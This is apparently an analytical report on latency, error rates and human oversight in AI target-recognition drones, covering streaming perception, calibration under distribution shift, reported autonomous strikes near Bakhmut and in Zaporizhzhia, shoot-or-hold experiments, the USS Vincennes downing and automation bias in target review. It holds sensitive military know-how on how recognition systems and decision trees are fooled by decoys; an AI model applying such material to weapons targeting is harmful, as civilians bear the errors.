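Larger images and larger models therefore help only up to a point. Li, Wang and Ramanan found a "sweet spot" between the fastest detectors, which make too many mistakes, and the most accurate ones, which produce results too late. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) reports that the best compromise also changes with the scene, and describes a system that adjusts its settings to match. In slow traffic, for example, a late result is still nearly correct, so the delay from using a slower, more accurate model does little harm.

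Adding processors improves the streaming score only slightly. *Chanakya* (2021) tested a standard detector on one processor and then simulated an unlimited number, which raised the score from 13.9 to 15.7 out of 100. With more processors, the system can start on every frame as soon as it arrives, but each frame still takes as long to process, so the results are just as late.

Sometimes a detector does better by waiting. Video frames arrive every 33 milliseconds. If the detector becomes free 30 milliseconds after the last frame, it can start on that frame at once or wait 3 milliseconds for the next. If it waits, its answer comes 3 milliseconds later but is based on a frame that is 33 milliseconds newer. Li, Wang and Ramanan call this result "paradoxical", since the system reduces its latency by briefly staying idle.

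Much of the later work tries to predict the scene as it will be when the detector's output is ready. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* did this for ordinary video. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) built a streaming benchmark for 3D object detectors, with delays that researchers can set to match their hardware. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies prediction to event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures at fixed intervals. Earlier work on these cameras mostly tried to make the detector faster.

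Prediction works well over short delays. If a car moving at 15 m/s brakes hard just after the camera has seen it, a forecast that assumes constant speed will be wrong by about 25 cm after a quarter of a second, compared with about 3.5 m without a forecast. After two seconds, the forecast will be wrong by about 16 m. Prediction corrects only the position. If the detector has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, the vehicle will still be misidentified even when its predicted position is accurate.

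Short latency is one reason a machine can outperform a pilot in the last seconds of a flight. According to CSIS, drone operators in Ukraine have signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 30 to 45 m in that time, but less than 4 m in the quarter of a second that the boat's software needs.

### Networks that can stop early

A recognition network processes an image in layers. The early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones combine these into parts and whole objects. Normally only the last layer produces an answer. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (2020) describes networks with additional classifiers partway through, each of which can produce its own answer. If one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network can stop there. A clear side view of a bus might leave at the first exit, while a half-hidden van might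 need all the layers.

This resembles Wald's test, which also stops early in easy cases. But Wald's test gathers new observations as it continues, whereas the later layers only process the same image further, so they don't necessarily produce a better answer.

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) measured how often the later layers of an image-recognition network fail to improve its answer. The experiment added classifiers at several depths of existing networks and tracked how each answer changed from layer to layer. For up to about 95 percent of images, the network had the right answer before the last layer, so the remaining computing was wasted. In up to about 50 percent of a network's errors, a classifier partway through had the right answer and the later layers changed it to a wrong one. The paper calls both effects "overthinking".

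Both percentages are maximums, and they don't show that stopping early halves the errors. Suppose a network gets 100 images out of 1,000 wrong, and 50 of those were right at some earlier exit. Stopping at the best exit for each image would leave only 50 errors. Stopping at the same early exit for every image would introduce other errors, because some images need the later layers. In practice, when to stop has to be decided from the network's own confidence, which can be misleading.

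Early exits clearly help under a deadline, because the network has some answer ready if time runs out. But the time they save is an average, and hard images take longest, so a deadline is most likely to interrupt those. Early exits also shorten only the network's share of the delay. On the waste-collecting boat, more than 200 milliseconds of delay would have remained even if the network had taken no time.

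### Errors that more computing does not cure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. A model trained on summer photographs may fail to recognize vehicles in winter because snow on their roofs and wheels changes the patterns it relies on. A larger model trained on the same photographs would also lack examples of snow.

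CSIS reports that target recognition performs well in controlled conditions but loses precision in combat. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images from ordinary cameras, and in the dense towns of eastern Ukraine, targets are hard to identify even with advanced sensors and well-trained operators. The enemy also deliberately changes how its equipment looks, so engineers have to keep retraining their models on recent footage.

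The confidence score on the screen may be high even when the identification is wrong. A network assigns each category a raw score and converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the only categories are "truck" and "car" and the raw score for "truck" is 3 points higher, "truck" gets 95 percent. That percentage shows how far one category leads the other. Like the drone-or-bird software described earlier, this network has no category for other objects, so it may also classify a haystack as one of the two with 95 percent confidence.

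Developers can check whether scores deserve trust by counting. If 95 percent of the labels with a score of 95 are right, the scores are well calibrated. But calibration holds only for the conditions in which someone did the counting. Suppose that in snow only 80 percent of those labels are right. The operator sees the same score as before, and the number of wrong labels has quadrupled. Running the same network again on the same image produces the same label and the same score. (A change in the base rate has a similar effect, as in the earlier comparison between the front and the town.)

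The CSIS study makes conflicting claims about decoys. Its summary says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Its chapter on target recognition lists decoys among the most pressing problems and says inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and people. Both claims can be true of different decoys. A model trained on pictures of a particular inflatable tank may spot it better than a tired soldier, but a new design will deceive the model until someone collects pictures of it, and every drone with that model will make the same mistake. The American X10D drone has a thermal camera for the kind of engine-heat check mentioned earlier.

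A correct label can also be the wrong basis for an attack. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit that CSIS describes, can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and artillery. Both soldiers and families use civilian cars, so recognising a minivan, however reliably, does not establish who is inside.

### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

The best-known field figures for Ukraine are the hit rates mentioned earlier, which rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent when the drone guides itself in the last stage of flight. CSIS bases them on interviews with people from several military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. CSIS does not present them as a count of flights, and some of the companies sell the technology.

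The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. Elsewhere the study gives a success rate of 10–15 percent for most small piloted drones and 30–50 percent for highly skilled operators. The guidance would therefore about double a skilled pilot's success rate and multiply an average pilot's by five or more. The study's summary of "three to four times" fits only the top of its 10–20 percent range. All of these figures still show a large improvement.

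A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the object the pilot locked on to, so hitting the wrong truck counts as a success if the pilot locked on to that truck.

Suppose pilots choose the wrong vehicle in one launch out of ten. At a hit rate of 15 percent, 100 launches produce 15 strikes, an average of 1.5 of them on the wrong vehicle. At 75 percent, they produce 75 strikes and 7.5 wrong ones. The share of wrong strikes stays at 10 percent, but each mistaken choice is now five times as likely to hurt someone. According to CSIS, units can often manage with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The total number of wrong strikes need not rise if units stop once they have hit their targets, but if they use the spare drones to attack more targets, wrong strikes rise along with correct ones.

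Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank or a trench but not necessarily the intended part of it. CSIS gives ZIR a "precision" of roughly 90 cm, which is a distance and does not measure how many of ZIR's target labels are right.

CSIS reports that target recognition range has improved from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. At 25 m/s, the increase from 300 m to 1 km lengthens the approach from 12 seconds to 40, which could leave much more time for checking. But at 1 km the same camera would capture the object with one-eleventh of the pixels. Better lenses and models can make up for this, and so can a lower threshold, which lengthens the range but produces more false positives. Range figures don't show which of these changes produced the improvement unless they come with an error rate.

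### The "Terminator mode" test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 several news outlets relayed a *New Scientist* report that drones had chosen and killed soldiers without any human control. The claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center. According to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Главком, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to a chosen part of the front near Bakhmut. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their software recognised. Operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

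Nobody has independently confirmed this. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the same report, adds that Kokhanovskyi was not present and that the ministry did not respond to questions. No recording of the attack exists. The belief that the drones killed the soldiers is based on what operators of piloted drones saw afterwards, and many other weapons were in use on that front.

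The accounts also differ on the death toll and the date. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two soldiers killed, while Главком reports several. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* dates the test to 2024, but Главком places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which would fit 2023 better.

Kokhanovskyi described the test as a single trial. He said Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. An officer from a drone regiment not involved in the test told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

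Even if every detail is true, the test provides little evidence of how accurate the drones were. Attacks on a truck and a few soldiers would explain only some of the ten drones, and it is unclear from the accounts what the others attacked. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with pilots, and that such an attack risks hitting civilians or the attacker's own troops.

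The mode also needed very little judgement from the software. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyi said in the version AVBrief quotes. Whoever drew the area's boundaries had in effect decided that everyone inside was a valid target, including any medic or any soldier trying to surrender.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The *New York Times* reported in August that the drone had chosen its exact target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the findings of Ukrainian officers and of specialists who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks took over for the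 last part of the flight. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up before it reached the tanks.

The headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) overstates the drone's autonomy, because people chose the petrol station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) presents the deaths as the first from AI-operated equipment, which would be wrong if the Bakhmut account is true. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports a narrower claim from Bondar, who considers the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, provided that the findings hold up.

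The evidence that drones from this series of attacks were autonomous is fairly strong but partly indirect. Investigators found small Nvidia computers, one of which held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code listing the objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The drones also had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita points out that this alone proves little, because a drone can follow a programmed route without an antenna.

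Reports disagree on where these computers came from. The Insider mentions the wreckage of other Russian drones as the source, and Rzeczpospolita describes two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* includes debris from the July attack among the sources. If The Insider is right, investigators inferred how the July drone worked partly from others like it.

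The software may have identified the propane tanks correctly and then failed to steer the drone around a wall, so the strike does not show that it recognised the wrong object. There is also no evidence that a lack of time caused the failure. The decision to attack a petrol station in a city had already put civilians in danger, and with perfect recognition the drone would have reached a store of explosive gas with people nearby.

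### Error rates that nobody has published

No army or manufacturer appears to have published a false positive rate for any of the target-recognition drones in use in Ukraine. There also appear to be no published figures for the share of real targets these drones fail to recognise, how often a locked-on drone switches to a neighbouring object, or how these rates change with distance, weather or decoys. Data on how often a label with a confidence score of, say, 90 percent is correct in combat is also unpublished. Developers may have measured some of this and kept it secret, since the results would show an enemy which decoys work.

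A few successful demonstrations can't establish a system's error rate. Amir reports one successful strike in the Swedish trial of January 2026 and gives no error rate. A system that picked the right target half the time would succeed in about half its demonstrations. To show with 95 percent confidence that a false positive rate is below 1 percent, a developer would have to test the system on about 300 different non-targets, under realistic conditions, without a single false positive.

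Combat records are a poor substitute because they mostly cover objects that a drone attacked, while a false positive rate also requires a count of the civilian cars, tractors and people that the software examined and correctly left alone. After a strike behind enemy lines, often nobody can inspect the wreck to find out what was hit.

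## What research on fast and slow human decisions shows

Psychologists have measured people's false positive and false negative rates by showing them armed and unarmed figures, on screens and on firing ranges. The results are relevant to the common claim that human judgement is the safeguard against mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons.

### What haste does to accuracy

In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon showed people pairs of lines that differed slightly in length and asked them to pick the longer or the shorter one. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, credits this experiment with the first evidence that the accuracy of a choice varies with the time it takes. When later researchers set deadlines or rewarded fast answers over careful ones, people answered faster and made more mistakes. The usual explanation, as in the drift-diffusion model, is that they lower their threshold,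 the amount of evidence they need before choosing.

People who set different thresholds are hard to compare. If one soldier takes 0.5 seconds and errs 10 percent of the time, and another takes 0.7 seconds and errs 5 percent of the time, the slower soldier may be more able or just more cautious. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued in 1977 that researchers should therefore measure performance at several speeds. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* adds that every decision process makes some compromise between speed and accuracy, even if nobody chose it. Comparing a soldier's error rate with a machine's is just as uninformative without their decision times.

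Some hurried answers are guesses. If a guess takes 0.2 seconds and is right half the time, while a careful answer takes 0.6 seconds and is always right, someone who guesses half the time will average 0.4 seconds and 75 percent correct. Lowering the threshold for every answer could produce the same averages, but here half the answers are based on no evidence. According to Heitz, an experiment by the psychologist Richard Swensson found both effects. People under pressure switched between guessing and answering carefully when the task was easy. On the hard task, accuracy still depended on speed after Swensson excluded the probable guesses.

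Haste can also make the evidence worse. Heitz notes that several researchers now doubt that the threshold alone explains the effect. In *The Hare and the Tortoise* (2014), Rae and colleagues found that people told to hurry both required less evidence and gathered evidence of lower quality. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, a person who halved the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would make errors 27 percent of the time. If haste also weakened the drift by a fifth, the error rate would be 31 percent.

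### Fast and slow thinking

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the idea that people think in two ways. System 1 is quick, automatic and effortless, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, and it takes a moment's work to see that it costs 5. On this account, a soldier's first impression that a man is holding a gun comes from System 1, and a soldier acting in haste has no time to check it with System 2.

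Melnikoff and Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features attributed to each type of thinking, fast or slow, don't reliably occur together. An experienced driver who brakes at a red light does so on purpose and could choose not to, as in slow thinking, but the action takes almost no effort, as in fast thinking.

Evans and Stanovich had already given a narrower definition in 2013, in reply to earlier critics. They defined slow thinking as thinking that uses working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and rearrange information, and fast thinking as thinking that doesn't. The two types usually differ in speed and effort too, but those differences don't define them. They also rejected the idea that fast thinking is always wrong and slow thinking always right. Melnikoff and Bargh's objection is therefore stronger against the popular version than against this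 one.

The popular version has nonetheless entered the debate about weapons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Heller repeats an estimate that people make almost 95 percent of their decisions by fast thinking, and suggests that the share is higher in combat. To produce that figure, someone would have to count decisions and sort each one into a type, which the critics think nobody can do. The narrower definition is more useful here because it implies that a person can have several minutes to decide and still not check a first impression, if other tasks are filling working memory.

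### When quick judgement can be trusted

Some experts are very good at deciding quickly. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them and took the first course of action that seemed workable. Another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, had come to distrust expert intuition, partly because as a young man he had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army very confidently but with very little success.

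Kahneman and Klein wrote a paper together in 2009 and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition is reliable if the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders see within minutes whether they were right, while someone who selects officers may not find out for years, if ever. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that the expert is right.

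Air defence often lacks this feedback, because crews seldom face a real attack. Heller describes a 1993 experiment in which naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. The officers could use radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and changes in speed and altitude. They tended to ignore base rates and the reliability of their sources, and they gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did this as much as trainees. Kahneman and Klein would expect this if experience had brought little feedback, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

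The order in which evidence arrives also affects decisions. In a 1995 study of Patriot operators, also covered in Heller's survey, misleading information influenced them more when it appeared early in an aircraft's track. A later, accurate cue often failed to correct the first impression.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer takes a more favourable view of quick methods, arguing that a simple rule can match or beat a slower analysis that uses all the available information. One type of rule, the fast-and-frugal tree, is a series of questions in which at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. In a tree for patients with a suspected heart attack, the doctor first checks for a particular change in the heart's electrical trace. If it is present, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the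 patient goes to an ordinary bed. Only the remaining patients need a third question, about a short list of other risk factors.

Simple decision trees do best when there are few past cases to learn from, roughly fewer than 80 in one set of simulations. A complicated formula fitted to so few cases will partly fit chance patterns in them. Researchers have designed a tree to help soldiers in Afghanistan tell suicide bombers from civilians in cars approaching a checkpoint.

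In a decision tree, the order of the exits (the answers that end the questioning) sets the threshold for classifying someone as an attacker. A tree whose first question can lead straight to "attacker" will produce more false positives than one whose first question can lead straight to "civilian". A tree is quick to use because its designers set this threshold beforehand, when they had time to think. It is also easy to learn, both for the people who use it and for an enemy who wants to be classified as a civilian.

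### Shoot-or-hold experiments

Keith Payne (2001) briefly showed students a Black or a white face, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. Without a strict time limit, the students rarely confused guns with tools, but they recognised guns faster after a Black face. When they had to answer within half a second, they made more mistakes, and they called a tool a gun more often after a Black face than after a white one.

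Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) used a video game in which players pressed "shoot" or "don't shoot" when a man appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet. With 850 milliseconds to answer, players were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. When the researchers cut the time to 630 milliseconds, players also shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Players could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they required less certainty before shooting a Black man.

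Heller describes these players as police officers, but they were students and other civilians. Correll and colleagues tested officers in 2007 and found that race affected how fast they responded but had little effect on whom they shot. Mekawi and Bresin combined 42 studies in 2015 and found a slightly lower threshold for shooting Black targets on average. In a more realistic simulator, James and colleagues (2016) found that police officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The size and even the direction of racial bias therefore seem to depend on who takes the test and how lifelike it is.

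Heller's survey describes research on other causes of error among soldiers and police. American military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think other people were holding guns. In an experiment by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, anxiety almost doubled the share of police officers' decisions that were wrong, to nearly 20 percent, and many of these errors were shots at surrendering suspects.

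Other experiments study habit. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people press a button for every digit that appears except 3. Because nearly every digit calls for a press, they often press for 3 as well. Wilson, Helton and colleagues (2015) adapted this task to simulate friendly fire, with most figures as enemies and a few as friends. When enemies were frequent, people fired faster and shot more friends.

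Head, Tenan and colleagues repeated this with live ammunition in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017). Twenty American infantry soldiers fired at silhouettes that popped up for 0.6 seconds, 25 to 100 metres away. White lines on each silhouette showed whether to shoot, and 80 percent were marked to be shot. Each soldier did this once after a 49-minute version of the digit task and once after watching a documentary about trains for just as long.

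| Result | After the documentary | After the digit task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots (errors in holding fire) | 32% | 48% |
| Failures to fire at a valid target | 6% | 7% |
| Hit rate | 78% | 76% |
| Response time | 0.795 s | 0.792 s |

Fatigue made the soldiers worse at holding fire but barely changed their aim or average speed. Only the rise in wrong shots was statistically significant. After the digit task, the soldiers who fired faster also tended to make more wrong shots.

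Even these rates can look good if someone counts only the shots. Each round had 24 valid targets and 6 silhouettes that soldiers were not supposed to shoot. If the wrong shots were all at those silhouettes, tired soldiers would fire at about 22 valid targets and 3 of the silhouettes, so about 89 percent of their shots would be justified even though they fired at half of the figures they were supposed to spare.

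Researchers disagree about whether people who fail to hold fire do not take in what they are looking at, or recognise it and respond anyway because the habit of responding is so strong. Bedi, Russell and Helton favour the second explanation in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (2024). The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a clearer picture helps a soldier who cannot recognise a friend, but not one who recognises the friend while already pulling the trigger.

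All of these tests are artificial. The 80 percent share of shoot targets encourages the habit under study, whereas most people a soldier meets on patrol among civilians are not targets. Still, some evidence suggests that the laboratory task measures a relevant ability. *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of soldiers, reports that attention tasks of this kind predict performance in augmented-reality shooting drills.

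### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the Iranian military. Seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft with a long-range radar and displayed the results to the crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to do that.

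| | What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Type | F-14 fighter | Airliner |
| Altitude | Descending | Climbing, above 13,000 feet when the captain fired |
| Speed | 450 knots in the last reports | About 360 knots |
| Identification code | A military code used by Iranian F-14s | The airliner was not sending this code |
| Route | Suspiciously far from the centre of the air corridor | Inside the corridor, 3 to 4 miles off centre |

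The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably began with the identification code. An operator had set his receiver to the area around Bandar Abbas and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the receiver may have picked up another aircraft's code. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. It was flying towards him at 5 to 6 miles a minute, and he wanted to act before it came much closer than 10 miles. Meanwhile he was directing the battle with the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had tilted the ship. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and got no answer.

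The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The investigators could not satisfactorily explain the false report.

*The Fog of War*, a later account by Navy historians at the Naval History and Heritage Command, traces the belief that the airliner was descending to a change of track number. The American frigate Sides was tracking the same airliner. The computers matched the two ships' tracks, kept Sides's number, 4131, for the airliner, and gave its old number, 4474, to an American Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Three other crew members also believed that the airliner was descending, and it is unclear whether they came to believe this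 independently.

Crowe argued that none of these errors decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's words, Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". If Crowe was right, the main cause was a default under which missing evidence counted as a reason to fire. Such a default produces more false positives as time gets shorter.

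Crowe's review was not neutral, because he had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the investigation contradicted him. The captain of Sides reached a different conclusion in the same few minutes, judging the contact to be an airliner because he saw a steady climb and no electronic emissions typical of an F-14. He didn't tell Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave a better picture. Sides was not fighting the gunboats, so its captain probably had more attention to spare.

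Five minutes was long enough to notice that the altitude was rising. But the main display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so people had to work out the trend from successive numbers while handling a gun battle. Crowe recommended looking into adding an indicator for this, which might have helped more than a few extra seconds.

A person approved this engagement, so the case is evidence against the claim that human approval is a sufficient safeguard. It doesn't show that Aegis would have done better alone. An automatic system would probably have read the altitude correctly, but the aircraft would still have been unidentified, flying towards the ship and not responding to warnings, so a system with the same default could have fired too.

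### Heller's argument about human soldiers

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his fear. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller finds little evidence that training removes their biases. He concludes that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. He accepts that people are better placed to judge in some cases, such as recognising that children with very realistic toy guns are playing. But he points out that a soldier who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die may not recognise this either.

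The experiments support his description of soldiers under strain, though he overstates some of the results. He appears to count Head and colleagues' experiment twice, once as a 16 percent increase in wrong shots and once as an error rate that "more than doubled". The rate rose by half, from 32 to 48 percent, which is an increase of 16 percentage points. Some of his other evidence concerns aim, such as an Army simulation in which a quarter of 2,000 soldiers scored below the minimum standard of 23 hits out of 40. A machine could easily shoot more accurately than those soldiers and still choose worse targets.

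Heller's comparison of humans and machines is weaker on the machine side. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that he compares real people with imagined weapons. They trace two of his accuracy figures to companies selling the technology. One, 94.78 percent for recognising objects, comes from a firm's own material. The other, nearly 95 percent for recognising weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure was measured in combat or reported with a false positive rate.

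Schwarz and Renic also dispute Heller's claim that recognising surrender involves "little more than object recognition". Human actions are particularly hard for computer vision to recognise, because the same action can look very different from one person to the next and different actions can look alike. They also object on moral grounds that a machine cannot understand what killing means, and this objection would stand however low the error rate.

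Heller is right that a person's involvement guarantees little. His prediction that machines will do better is unproven because nobody has published the battlefield error rates needed to test it. Even with those rates, a single overall ranking of people and machines might mean little. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a system's reliability depends on who uses it and where, so a machine's laboratory score is not directly comparable to a person's.

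### Which findings apply to machines

The trade-off between speed and accuracy applies to both people and machines, but the quality of the evidence falls for different reasons. A hurried person attends less closely, while a program processes images the same way unless someone replaces it with a simpler one or gives it worse images.

Machines can make errors similar to people's, but for different reasons, since they don't get tired, frightened or angry and don't have to stop a finger from pulling a trigger. A program trained on pictures of which four-fifths show targets may learn to favour the answer "target", much as Head and colleagues' soldiers got used to firing. Biased training examples could also teach it to label a man a target on less evidence if he wears certain clothes.

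Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their conditions for trusting intuition also apply to recognition programs. Such a program needs a regular environment and accurate feedback to learn from. In war it often has neither, because the enemy changes its equipment and many wrecks go uninspected. The dispute over two kinds of thinking concerns the human mind and has no direct bearing on software.

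Several of the failures on the Vincennes could also happen in a system with no crew. A program would also misidentify the airliner if it relied on a receiver still pointed at Bandar Abbas. It would also follow an "assumed hostile" rule more consistently than a captain would.

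## Human approval of machine recommendations under time pressure

When a person has to approve every target, the number of reviewers and the time they take limit how many targets a force can attack. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case can handle 180 an hour, while one who spends five minutes can handle 12. Reviewing the 5,000 targets a day quoted for the American Maven Smart System would take about 52 people working eight-hour shifts at five minutes a case, or four people at 20 seconds a case.

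Delays begin well before reviewers reach their limit, because proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose every review takes exactly five minutes and proposals reach a single reviewer at random times. With 6 proposals an hour, each waits an average of 2.5 minutes before its review starts. The average wait rises to 12.5 minutes with 10 an hour and 27.5 minutes with 11, although the reviewer could in theory handle 12. Tanks that will move in twenty minutes may be gone before the review starts. Staff can add reviewers, drop proposals or shorten each review, and shortening reviews is usually the easiest.

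### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistake only if they have information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. In an earlier example, software examined 1,000 objects, of which 50 were valid targets, and produced 95 target labels on average, half of them wrong. Suppose a reviewer can check each label against a second source, such as a thermal camera, and rejects 90 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the correct ones. The table shows how many labels pass review.

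| Review | Correct labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Second source, time to check every label | 42.8 | 4.8 | 90% |
| Second source, time to check half, the rest approved | 45.1 | 26.1 | 63% |
| Second source, time to check half, the rest rejected | 21.4 | 2.4 | 90% |

A reviewer who sees only the image the software used, and finds it convincing every time, approves every recommendation and leaves precision at 50 percent. More time doesn't help in that case, and neither does consulting a database that the software also used.

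When reviewers have time to check only half the labels, approving the rest unread lets through more than five times as many wrong labels as a full review. Rejecting the rest keeps precision at 90 percent, but the force then attacks fewer than half of the valid targets.

Human judgement can also make the results worse. If the software is right in 90 percent of cases, the person is right in 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent, the two disagree in 26 percent of cases. The software is right in about 69 percent of those disagreements, so a person who always overruled it would double the error rate from 10 percent to 20. Target approval differs slightly because the reviewer can stop an attack but cannot add a target that the software missed, so review reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

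### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The same person can make both errors on the same day, and a measure that corrects one does not correct the other.

More accurate software can make automation bias more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors with advice that was consistently very accurate than with advice of varying accuracy. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each will work for about eight hours, on average, to find one mistake. It is hard to stay alert for that long when nearly every check confirms the recommendation.

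The claim that the crew of USS Vincennes showed algorithm aversion by rejecting a correct identification from Aegis is less convincing, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type.

### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged from pictures whether military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as tail shape. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer. In most test rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

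People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI.

However, changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias, because switching to follow correct advice fixes a mistake. Most participants could also hardly do the task. During practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so these results may be weak evidence about trained operators.

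Kahn and colleagues therefore ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the matched public.

These percentages look low partly because they count every round with AI advice at the easier level, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI.

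Even these figures include people who were wrong before they received the advice. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people who had first answered correctly. If participants did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed the minds of roughly 10 percent of the cadets and 35 percent of the members of the public who had been right.

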